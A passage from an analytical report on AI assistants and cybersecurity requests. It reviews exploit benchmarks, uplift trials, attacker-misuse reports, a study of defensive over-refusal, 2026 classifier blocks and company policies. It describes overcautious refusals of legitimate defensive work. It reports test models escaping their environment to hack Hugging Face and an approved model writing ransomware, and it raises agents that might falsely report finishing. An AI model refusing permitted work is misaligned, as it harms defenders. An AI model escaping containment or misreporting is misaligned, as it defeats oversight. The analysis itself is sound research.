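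Other experiments from that year gave mixed results. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) describes a system that reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs. Some of them had no public proof of concept, so the system can't have been merely copying. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 flaws in web software. They did well on simple flaws in code libraries, but consistently failed when the target had several connected parts and required a login, and did poorly with incomplete information. *FORGE* (2026), which compares several of these projects, cites a best result of only 13% on 40 critical flaws in web applications, for agents that had been told about the flaw. The range from 13% to 87% probably depends as much on which flaws the researchers chose, and how much of the set-up they did themselves, as on the ability of the models.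 Fang and colleagues, for example, left out every flaw that they couldn't reproduce.

The newest models can do more than earlier ones. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times. The agents frequently broke in through a different flaw from the one they were given. Models this capable sometimes don't need a published description of a flaw, and in those cases withholding an explanation of it would not have stopped them.

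### Trials with people

To measure how much an assistant helps people, rather than what an AI agent can do alone, researchers need a comparison group that works without an assistant. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI models between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks.

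Most of the differences in completion rates were too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

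AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Refusals reduced the gain somewhat. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

Two studies of hacking competitions suggest that experienced people gain more from AI. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and found large gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The competition was not a controlled trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in many ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity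 Competitions* (2026) offers a possible reason for the gap, which is that beginners follow wrong answers they can't recognise. The rate of AI errors was 42% among people with little or no experience with AI, compared with 17% among AI experts. When the AI proposed a next step without being asked, users who approved it typically did so within 14 seconds.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the RAND trial, because a chatbot can help a beginner start on an easy problem even if a team needs some skill to supervise an agent on a hard one. However, the skill needed to use agents seems to be falling. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers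 gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

Human participants had failed at the harder challenges when given up to eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has abilities that non-experts lacked in 2025. They add that the challenges had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, so success against a real organisation would be harder.

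### What this implies about explanation

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether someone can build or carry out an attack, which is the sixth rung of the ladder or higher. Fang and colleagues measured how much a public document helps an AI system, and the RAND trial measured how much an AI system helps a person. Neither measured how much an explanation helps a person who already has the document, though the results still allow some inferences.

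An explanation probably adds little for an expert, who can read the public record without help. The difficult parts of CVE-GENIE's work were setting up the software, writing the exploit and checking it, and an attacker with a clear summary of the record would still have to do all three.

Beginners may gain more, since the help that RAND's novices received with the first questions was more like explanation than building an exploit. But almost none of them finished the harder attacks, so understanding the beginning was not enough. An explanation might still matter if it leads a curious person to continue and an agent can then do the rest.

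Agents also make understanding less important to attackers. An attacker with a capable agent can give it the write-up directly and never read a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who gave the AI a general goal and often did not understand the systems they were robbing. An administrator still has to understand a flaw well enough to decide whether to take a service offline.

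A fix may be public for hours or days before anyone explains what was wrong with the old code. Ullah and colleagues had CVE-GENIE study fixes because knowing the cause of a flaw helps in writing an exploit for it. An assistant that works out the cause before anyone has published it could therefore save an attacker real work. Once the researcher's write-up is public, the same answer adds almost nothing.

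### What attackers have asked assistants for

AI companies can see what people ask their hosted models, and several publish reports about the attackers they catch. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Some of the requests were for basic help with published material. A North Korean group asked about publicly reported vulnerabilities, and a Chinese group had technical papers translated. OpenAI concluded that its models gave these groups only limited help beyond what they could get from public tools without AI, and Microsoft had not seen any particularly new methods of attack.

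Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers who had used AI to work more productively had, over the previous year, also begun deploying malware that used AI models while it ran. The February 2026 edition again emphasised productivity, in tasks such as studying targets, deceiving people and writing malware. According to Grid the Grey's summary of that edition, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google had seen no breakthrough capabilities among state groups.

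According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), attackers most commonly use language models as other people do, for research and for solving technical problems. One North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google judged that this gave the group a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically have built without AI. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases so that it would examine code more like an expert.

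APT45's use of AI is the clearest reported case in which asking about public flaws seems to have helped an attacker. The number of questions appears to have mattered more than any single answer, and the group was also testing exploits. An account that works through thousands of CVEs looks very different from an administrator who asks about one.

The same edition describes criminals who planned to use a previously unknown flaw that Google believes they found and exploited with AI's help. That goes well beyond explaining published research, and later reports have focused on such uses. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) covers a September report in which Google warned that AI was extending the reach of attackers with fewer resources. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes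 the present advantage as efficiency, because attackers can do the same research and coding with less of their own time. The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) finds attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to groups of agents that work autonomously.

Anthropic found the same shift in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, the AI did much more than answer questions. It searched for targets, broke into systems and copied data, either directly or by coordinating other agents. The company judges uplift by how fast an attacker works (speed), how many victims they can handle (scale) and how far into each system they get (depth). AI changed outcomes by those measures. Some break-ins took only two or three hours, and one French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside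 at least 14.

The methods were mostly familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new kind of technique. Published research still played a part, as a criminal affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect vulnerability reports submitted to companies' reward programmes to study particular targets. But the report gives little reason to think these attackers lacked plain explanations of public flaws. It also covers the most notable cases rather than typical misuse, and Anthropic could only estimate how the same attackers would have done without AI.

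A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, at 67.3% of accounts, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how well they coordinate AI systems rather than for their technical skill.

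We can't tell from this sample how often attackers ask for summaries. A person who requests malware is likely to lose their account, while one who asks what a CVE means looks like any student or administrator and probably keeps it. The sample may therefore greatly undercount attackers' requests for explanations. Any requests it misses would be very hard to tell apart from everyone else's, so a company could stop them only by refusing a great many honest people.

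### The open-weight argument

Another reason to answer is that an open-weight model will explain the same document. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have typically been six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. Some recent releases have been competitive on particular tasks.

This argument is strong for summaries. Explaining a page of text is much easier than exploiting a flaw, so a model that is a year behind on exploits can still explain a write-up well. Ullah and colleagues used a small model for summarizing in 2025. The smallest open models run on an ordinary laptop, and many websites offer larger ones through a chat page, often with nothing to install.

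The argument that attackers could use open models instead is weaker on the higher rungs, where those models' lag behind hosted ones matters. In 2024, all eight open models that Fang and colleagues tested failed on every flaw. Open models have improved greatly since then, but attackers still go to a lot of trouble to get access to hosted ones. Anthropic describes criminals who steal customers' access keys and sell them, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The National CIO Review reports that underground prices for stolen AI access more than doubled in 2026. These buyers would have little reason to pay if open models served them equally well, though part of the attraction may be that a stolen key hides the attacker's identity and makes someone else pay for the usage.

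A refusal can stop someone who isn't determined, such as a bored teenager, even though a professional criminal will switch models. It prevents more when the request is to build or run an attack, because the alternatives require more skill, money or patience. Refusing to explain an attack prevents little, because the teenager can usually read an article or watch a video instead.

Refusing a request can also leave the company with less information about attackers. When attackers use a hosted assistant, the company can study their requests, warn victims and close the attackers' accounts, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done. Once someone switches to a model running on their own computer, nobody else sees their requests.

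## What do defenders lose when an assistant refuses?

When an assistant refuses, a defender loses whatever the answer would have added to the help they can already get. With a well-known flaw, that may be a few minutes, because an administrator can read the vendor's notice or ask a different assistant. If a public write-up is so clear that an assistant can add little for an attacker, it can also add little for an equally skilled defender. But many administrators don't specialise in attacks and learn less from a write-up on their own. Defenders also need help with material that nobody has explained in public, such as the logs of a break-in on their own network.

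Explanations help defenders decide what to fix first. An administrator with thirty pending updates and one maintenance window this week wants to know whether the Brackenfile flaw works without a login, and whether it matters on a server that only staff can reach. A product engineer explains in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that when a popular exploit affects software they use, the next step is to find out whether the public proofs of concept could work against their own services.

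Analysts who write detection rules need to know what traces an attack leaves in logs or on disk, so a summary that only calls the flaw serious doesn't help them. Responders want to know during a break-in what a strange command did, which passwords the intruder accessed and what to shut off. Students need explanations of old attacks because without them they will struggle to recognise new ones.

### The *Defensive Refusal Bias* study

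In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, measured how often models refuse to help defenders. They studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems while professional attackers try to break in. The competition permits this activity, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as an error.

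The researchers tested three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as statements that the model can't help, appeals to policy and warnings about misuse. Flat refusals, polite deflections and deliberately vague advice all counted as refusals.

The program found 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the total. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The team then searched the requests for 11 words common in accounts of attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of those that didn't. Refusals also varied greatly by task.

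| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused students who mentioned having permission more often than those who didn't. They refused 21.8% of requests that referred to the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorization, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote those requests to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim marks a request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to treat it as a sign of a jailbreak attempt because people attempting jailbreaks often pose as security researchers.

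The models don't seem to have relied on a simple list of forbidden words. The team trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the presence of a sensitive word or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. The refusal rates also imply that about 250 of the 291 refusals involved none of the 11 words, so a student could not have avoided most refusals by choosing a milder word.

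### Limits of the study

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without sensitive words as "semantically equivalent" to the others, meaning that they asked for the same things in different language. But the team sorted the requests by searching for words and did not pair each one with a neutral version. Someone who uses the word "exploit" may want an exploit. One refused request in the paper was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. The student may well have been honest, but wanted the assistant to build an attack tool, not explain one. The 2.72 ratio therefore reflects both the words people used and what they wanted.

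Some of the groups were also very small. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained a sensitive word, and that about ten of these also claimed authorization. The models refused half of those ten, or roughly five requests, and the paper presents this as its highest refusal rate. The paper's text doesn't give counts for the separate tasks, and a rate of 43.8% could come from as few as 16 requests.

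The program that counted refusals also made mistakes. Three of the researchers judged 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program found refusals in 50%. The reported agreement between them implies that about a third of the answers the program flagged were not refusals. One of its search phrases was "potentially malicious", which appears naturally in good security advice. This might partly explain the surprising figure for system hardening, a task that involves less talk of attacks than malware analysis does.

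The rewriting test is better evidence about authorization because it compares two versions of the same requests. But the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is only about ten refusals. Some of that could be chance variation in the models' answers, since Campbell and colleagues don't report what happened when they repeated the requests unchanged.

Each conversation in the study was a single request and answer, so we don't know how many students would have got help by asking again. In the RAND trial, many participants who were refused sent follow-up messages. We also don't know whether refusals made any team's defence worse. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have shown this, but they report no result.

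Companies have also replaced all three models since 2024 and changed how they handle security requests, so the figures don't measure how often current assistants refuse. They do show that well-known models refused many people with a legitimate purpose, and they give some reason to doubt that stating the purpose helped.

### The complaints of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safety classifiers that screened requests for high-risk cybersecurity content. That month a security researcher asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks. Git hooks are scripts that run automatically when a programmer uses git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. According to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the researcher received a notice that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's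 usage policy, with a suggestion to switch to an older model or apply for verified access. Anthropic approved the researcher a few days later, and the model then wrote ransomware, which approval was not supposed to allow.

The newsletter AppSec Santa describes a blocked request that was much closer to published research. Its author was studying a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through a hijacked software package and looked for AI coding assistants on the victim's computer. Three security companies had already published analyses. The author asked Claude Code to explain how a script in the worm stole login details, and a classifier blocked the request. The author applied for verified access at noon, received it at 3:27 that afternoon, sent much the same question again and got a full explanation.

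This request was for an explanation of the worm's own code, which goes further than summarizing one of the published analyses. The author, who reconstructed the wording from memory, calls the block "the right call" because someone building a similar worm could have asked the same thing. Anthropic's later list of permitted uses for Fable 5 includes malware reverse engineering, so the block would probably have been a mistake under that list. The author lost an afternoon. A company with the worm on its machines might have lost far more from a delay of three and a half hours.

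More complaints came in June, after the release of Fable 5. Palmiotti and other researchers complained to journalists. Fable had refused Palmiotti's request to read a blog post. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* relays an anonymous Reddit user's complaint that Fable passed all their software security questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, but nobody can check what the user asked.

These complaints are easy to confuse with a dispute over a government ban that began the same week. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security experts, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, published a letter saying the ban had taken the best models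 from defenders. They wanted the government to restore access to the models, and their letter is not evidence that they opposed Fable's safeguards.

The ban ended on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier, which Anthropic admitted would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

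In November techtipsy gave an example involving an ordinary developer. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product, and it found a flaw that needed a one-line fix. A safeguard then stopped the work. Anthropic lists repairing an already identified flaw as a harmless use, so it presumably didn't intend this block either.

These accounts show that the blocks happened, but not how common they are. People who get a useful answer rarely write a blog post about it, and none of the writers says how many similar requests went through.

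### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious reported case happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent system broke into part of the company's network over a weekend and stole credentials. The company's responders needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The responders first sent the material to leading models run by other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. With its help they worked out the order of events, listed the stolen credentials, collected traces that would help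 them recognise the intruder, and separated real damage from decoys. This work took hours instead of the usual days.

The responders were mostly asking the assistant to explain a log they already had, but they couldn't have looked up the answer, because the log was private and nobody had written about the attack. Refusing deprived them of an explanation they needed without keeping much from the attacker, who already knew what the commands did. The providers, however, couldn't be sure who was asking.

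It is less clear how much the blocks harmed the defenders. Cisco Talos says that having to change models delayed the response, but Hugging Face's own disclosure doesn't mention a delay. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

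David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further, saying that the guardrails had impaired defence and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) that responders can't risk having a tool refuse to examine an attack or flag their account during an emergency. Delangue also has a commercial interest in open models, since his company hosts them.

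Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in. The company had been testing their hacking abilities with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers, and the models had escaped the test environment to look for the answers. The case is still strong evidence that safeguards can block a defender in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that criminals have unrestricted tools, because the attack came from a company's experiment. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face verified access to its models.

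### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

Campbell and colleagues measured refusals in the models' own answers, but most of the complaints of 2026 seem to be about classifiers, so it is a mistake to use the study's 12.2% to estimate how often Fable blocks honest users. Model refusals and classifiers also fail in different ways.

When a model refuses, the user can still explain what the answer is for, ask for less detail or accept a safe completion. This may not work, and the study's results on authorization suggest that it sometimes makes things worse, but it gives the user a chance to correct a misunderstanding. When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a standard notice and may not know which part of the request caused the block.

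Because Opus 4.8 takes over requests that Fable blocks, users may lose some quality rather than the whole answer. The difference may be negligible for a summary of a blog post. But Hugging Face reportedly tried both Opus and Fable, and techtipsy complains that the older model also resisted some protective work. Users may lose more from a limit they can't see, because they don't know to look for help elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic briefly placed covert limits on the use of Fable for AI research, separate from its cyber safeguards, and reversed the policy after an outcry.

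Anthropic's reply to the complaints, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is that it deliberately accepts some false blocks so that it can offer the model's other abilities widely. This is a reasonable defence if the alternative was to keep the model from the public, because a security researcher who can't use Fable for part of the job can still use it for everything else.

The reply is less convincing for the classifier added in July. It targeted a method that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable to identify flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic itself describes this as routine defensive work that revealed no special ability. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the method more than 99% of the time but gives no figure for the harmless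 requests it also stops, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Who bears the cost

Campbell and colleagues measured how often three models refused. The consequences for defenders, such as lost hours, poor decisions or break-ins that an answer might have prevented, appear only in individual accounts and arguments about what is likely. The same is true of how these consequences differ between groups.

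Small teams probably lose more than large ones. Hugging Face could switch models during an emergency because running open-weight models is its business. Cisco Talos argues that most organisations lack the hardware and skilled staff to do that. Buying suitable processors can take months, and a company that rents a model from another provider may face similar safeguards. Talos recommends that security teams count how often their assistants refuse, which would provide some evidence. Talos is a security vendor giving its opinion, and it offers no such counts, but most organisations do have fewer resources for running models than Hugging Face.

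Independent researchers often have no employer to arrange access for them. Working alone doesn't rule a researcher out, since AppSec Santa, a one-person publication, got approval within hours. But its author thinks it helped to have published work tied to a named organisation, and a student or newcomer may have none. Techtipsy objected to the terms of Anthropic's programme, which include a wait of several business days, a copy of an identity document and the loss of any exemption from data retention. An engineer who must protect a company's code may be unable to give up that exemption.

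People who don't read English well may also lose more when an assistant refuses. Much security research appears in English, and someone who relies on an assistant to translate a warning can't simply read the original after a refusal. A general translation tool may handle the technical passages badly. This loss is plausible but hasn't been measured. Campbell and colleagues don't break down their results by language, and none of the complaints described here concerns a translation.

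The trade in stolen access to hosted models suggests that refusals hinder some attackers too, although critics of safeguards often say they don't. But a criminal can switch to an unrestricted model without asking anyone, while an employee may have to use the assistant their company approved.

Campbell and colleagues predict that refusals could disrupt automated defensive agents most, though they did not test any. A person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand. An agent that is supposed to detect an intruder, analyse the malware and secure the machine might stop at the second step, and might even report that it had finished. Its instructions are also likely to say that it has authority to investigate attacks, and such statements were associated with more refusals in the study.

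Whether this happens depends on how developers build the agent. They can program it to retry a failed request or alert a person. Cisco Talos describes another arrangement, in which software detects refusals and passes the refused requests to a smaller model that the organisation controls. The organisation then has to maintain both systems and make sure the second model interprets requests the same way as the first.

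## What do AI companies' written rules say?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules detailed enough to compare with the ladder of requests, at least for ordinary users whose identity hasn't been verified. OpenAI's rules depend heavily on where dangerous text comes from, so the model is allowed to rework a passage the user supplies even if it shouldn't write that passage itself. Anthropic sorts requests by the kind of security work they involve, regardless of who supplied the text.

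### How OpenAI's transformation rule changed

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, included a rule against providing information hazards, meaning information that is dangerous in itself. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists this rule beside others on privacy and creators' rights. But OpenAI made a broad exception for transformation tasks, because it wanted the model never to refuse to transform or analyse content the user had supplied. Taken literally, this exception covered any attack write-up a user pasted in, however complete.

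The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec classed information hazards as restricted content but still let the model transform them, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Model Spec*), the model must never produce prohibited content, even by transforming it. This class contains only sexual material involving minors. The model may produce restricted content, which includes information hazards and sensitive personal data, only by transforming what the user supplied, even if the purpose is educational or historical.

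By then "never refuse" had become an instruction to comply with "limited requests". These include translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying and formatting text that the user has put directly into the conversation. OpenAI attached several conditions:

- The model should use only material from the user's text, without adding dangerous content or refining dangerous details.
- It should not create or infer parts that are missing.
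- It should not clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit acts.
- It should not use a title or web address from the user to retrieve disallowed content.
- It should not carry out a forbidden action because the user describes it as a translation.

OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text gains little from seeing it in another form, and that many simpler tools can translate, format or check spelling. It also wants to support legitimate work such as content moderation, where people have to classify unpleasant material.

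The argument is weaker for a user who can't read the original, or for a group like APT45 that puts thousands of CVEs through a model. Each of the group's requests might comply with the rule. OpenAI leaves this problem to monitoring and blocking outside the Model Spec, partly because the model often can't see enough context to recognise misuse.

The condition about missing parts has better support, since systems such as CVE-GENIE can supply what a researcher withheld on purpose.

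### The version of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in 2026. In August, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises, and removed advice written for older models. None of the listed changes concerned transformation tasks.

OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October, reorganizing the Model Spec around five values, one of which is harm minimization. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compared the new headings with those of August in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) and found that "Minimize harm" had replaced "Stay in bounds", the chapter that contained the transformation rule in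 2025.

The transformation rule is probably still in the updated Model Spec. 日本時事新聞 describes the main additions and deletions, and the rule is not among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a line-by-line comparison and found the new document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, with the same red lines. A small wording change could still matter, because the rule's scope depends heavily on phrases such as "directly provided".

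Some of the additions apply when the assistant acts as an agent. Mowshowitz notes that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent asked to attack a "practice" server should therefore not assume that any damage would be imaginary.

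Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for security research, where the hard cases are in the middle of the ladder and the bottom and top are fairly easy to judge.

### OpenAI's rules, rung by rung

OpenAI wants the model to withhold "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. The first two rungs cause no difficulty because the name of a flaw and a list of affected versions contain no such steps.

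When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants its models to give a neutral, factual answer without step-by-step instructions. Its examples involve drugs, pathogens and bombs, so readers have to work out how the rule applies to software. For instance, a model may describe an illegal drug and its dangers but not give the recipe. By analogy, the model could explain that Brackenfile's older page never checked whether the visitor had logged in, without giving the exact requests an intruder would send.

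On the third rung, a user who pastes in the Portuguese post should get a full translation, including the proof of concept. A user who supplies only a link might get less, because the transformation exception doesn't cover disallowed content the assistant would have to retrieve. The assistant could still summarize the rest of the page. This distinction lets the assistant check easily whether the user already has the text, but it adds little security when anyone can open the page.

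It is also unclear whether a short proof of concept for a flaw with an available fix counts as restricted content. If it doesn't, the model can discuss it without an exception, whether the user provides a link or pastes the text.

OpenAI wants its models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and web pages as information, with no authority unless the user or developer grants it. If a write-up about attacks on AI systems includes a command addressed to a model, the assistant should describe the command rather than obey it.

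The assistant can easily explain the cause, which is the fourth rung, if the write-up gives one. If it doesn't, the assistant can still discuss the type of mistake in general terms. The ban on inferring missing parts applies to disallowed content, so it would stop the assistant from reconstructing an attack but not from explaining why a login check matters.

The OpenAI Model Spec's closest example to a request about detection and repair is about shoplifting. A shopkeeper asks which methods to look out for, and OpenAI wants the model to list them without detailed instructions, although a thief could use the same list. OpenAI calls the thief's use of it "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and leaves it to its usage policies, under which it may act against the user's account.

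The sixth and seventh rungs go beyond the transformation exception. A working exploit for Brackenfile would add detail that the write-up lacked, and adapting it for a rival product would add even more. Under the 2025 wording, an ordinary user should probably get a safe completion for both. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company has trained models to give such answers since GPT-5. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training models to refuse, especially for dual-use questions. Its example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which might come from someone planning a display or building a bomb.

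This reading of the sixth rung is an inference, because the public Spec has no rule specifically about exploits. Approved defenders can get more help through Daybreak.

The eighth rung, taking files from a company's server without permission, is clearer because it is illegal in most places and OpenAI wants the model to refuse help with illicit behaviour. The transformation exception applies only to information, so a user can't turn an attack into a permitted task by pasting in the commands and asking the agent to run them.

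A user's stated purpose can also change the answer on the lower rungs, but mostly toward refusal. If a user says they want to steal a competitor's files, the model should refuse even information that it would give to someone else. If the purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions, and it should never question the user in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI states that restricted content has no "good cause" exception, even for legitimate research. Under this rule, an honest administrator who explains why they need an exploit gets the same answer as an attacker who hides their plans.

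### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published lists of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. Penetration testing, which appears in the table, is an authorized attempt to break into a system. Reverse engineering malware means taking a malicious program apart to work out what it does.

| Category | Some of Anthropic's examples | What the classifiers should do |
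|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing or modifying malware; evading security software; removing stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; penetration testing; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block "a large fraction" |
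| Benign use | Asking about historical vulnerabilities; high-level descriptions of attacks; reverse engineering malware; log analysis; fixing known flaws | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic accepts that defenders also do some of the things it prohibits, such as testing whether an intruder could evade their software. The company blocks these activities because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal or could cause very serious harm.

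The high-risk dual use category includes much of the daily work of security professionals. In Anthropic's view, honest requests in this category differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't check either from the text of a request, so Anthropic expects to block these requests for ordinary users.

Most of the ladder fits these categories easily. The first rung is benign if the flaw is old. The second resembles patch management, which is also on the benign list. Anthropic also lists the fifth rung's tasks as benign: analyzing logs, searching for intruders and fixing known flaws. Building a Brackenfile exploit is exploit development, so the classifiers should block it even if the administrator wants to run it only on a test server. Adapting it for another product is also exploit development, and using it to take a company's files would involve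 both unauthorized access and data theft.

The third and fourth rungs are less certain because Anthropic doesn't list summarizing or translating a technical write-up in any category. It treats news, education and high-level descriptions as benign, which suggests that it would allow an ordinary summary. But a detailed account of a new exploit is not high-level, and a flaw disclosed that morning is not historical, though Anthropic doesn't say how old a flaw must be to count as historical. The uncertainty is therefore greatest in the first hours after disclosure.

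The lists also contain no exception for text that the user supplies. Suppose an analyst pastes in a malicious script and asks for it in a more readable layout. OpenAI names formatting as a permitted transformation, but under Anthropic's lists the request could be either malware reverse engineering, which is benign, or malware modification, which is prohibited. A human reader would probably see that the analyst wants to understand the script, but a classifier must infer this from the words of the request.

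Whether a request to find flaws counts as high-risk or low-risk dual use depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model can find, but sees a benefit in letting Fable find and fix flaws that many models can find. If competitors' models catch up, the same request should move from high-risk to low-risk. A developer who asks whether a product has the same mistake as Brackenfile can't know in advance which category the answer will fall into.

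Anthropic also publishes a constitution, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. A model trained on such a document presumably has more freedom to decide how much detail an explanation needs, but it can't use that freedom when a classifier has already blocked the request.

### The safety margin

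Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, and if it blocks only those that look clearly dangerous, some disguised attacks will get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. The benign and low-risk requests blocked as a result make up the safety margin, which is larger for Fable 5 than for Anthropic's earlier models.

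In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 10,000 security requests are harmful. A lenient classifier stops 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 harmless requests, which is 99. A stricter classifier stops 99 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 6% of the harmless ones, which is 594. The stricter classifier stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 495 more harmless ones, or 55 for each additional harmful request stopped.

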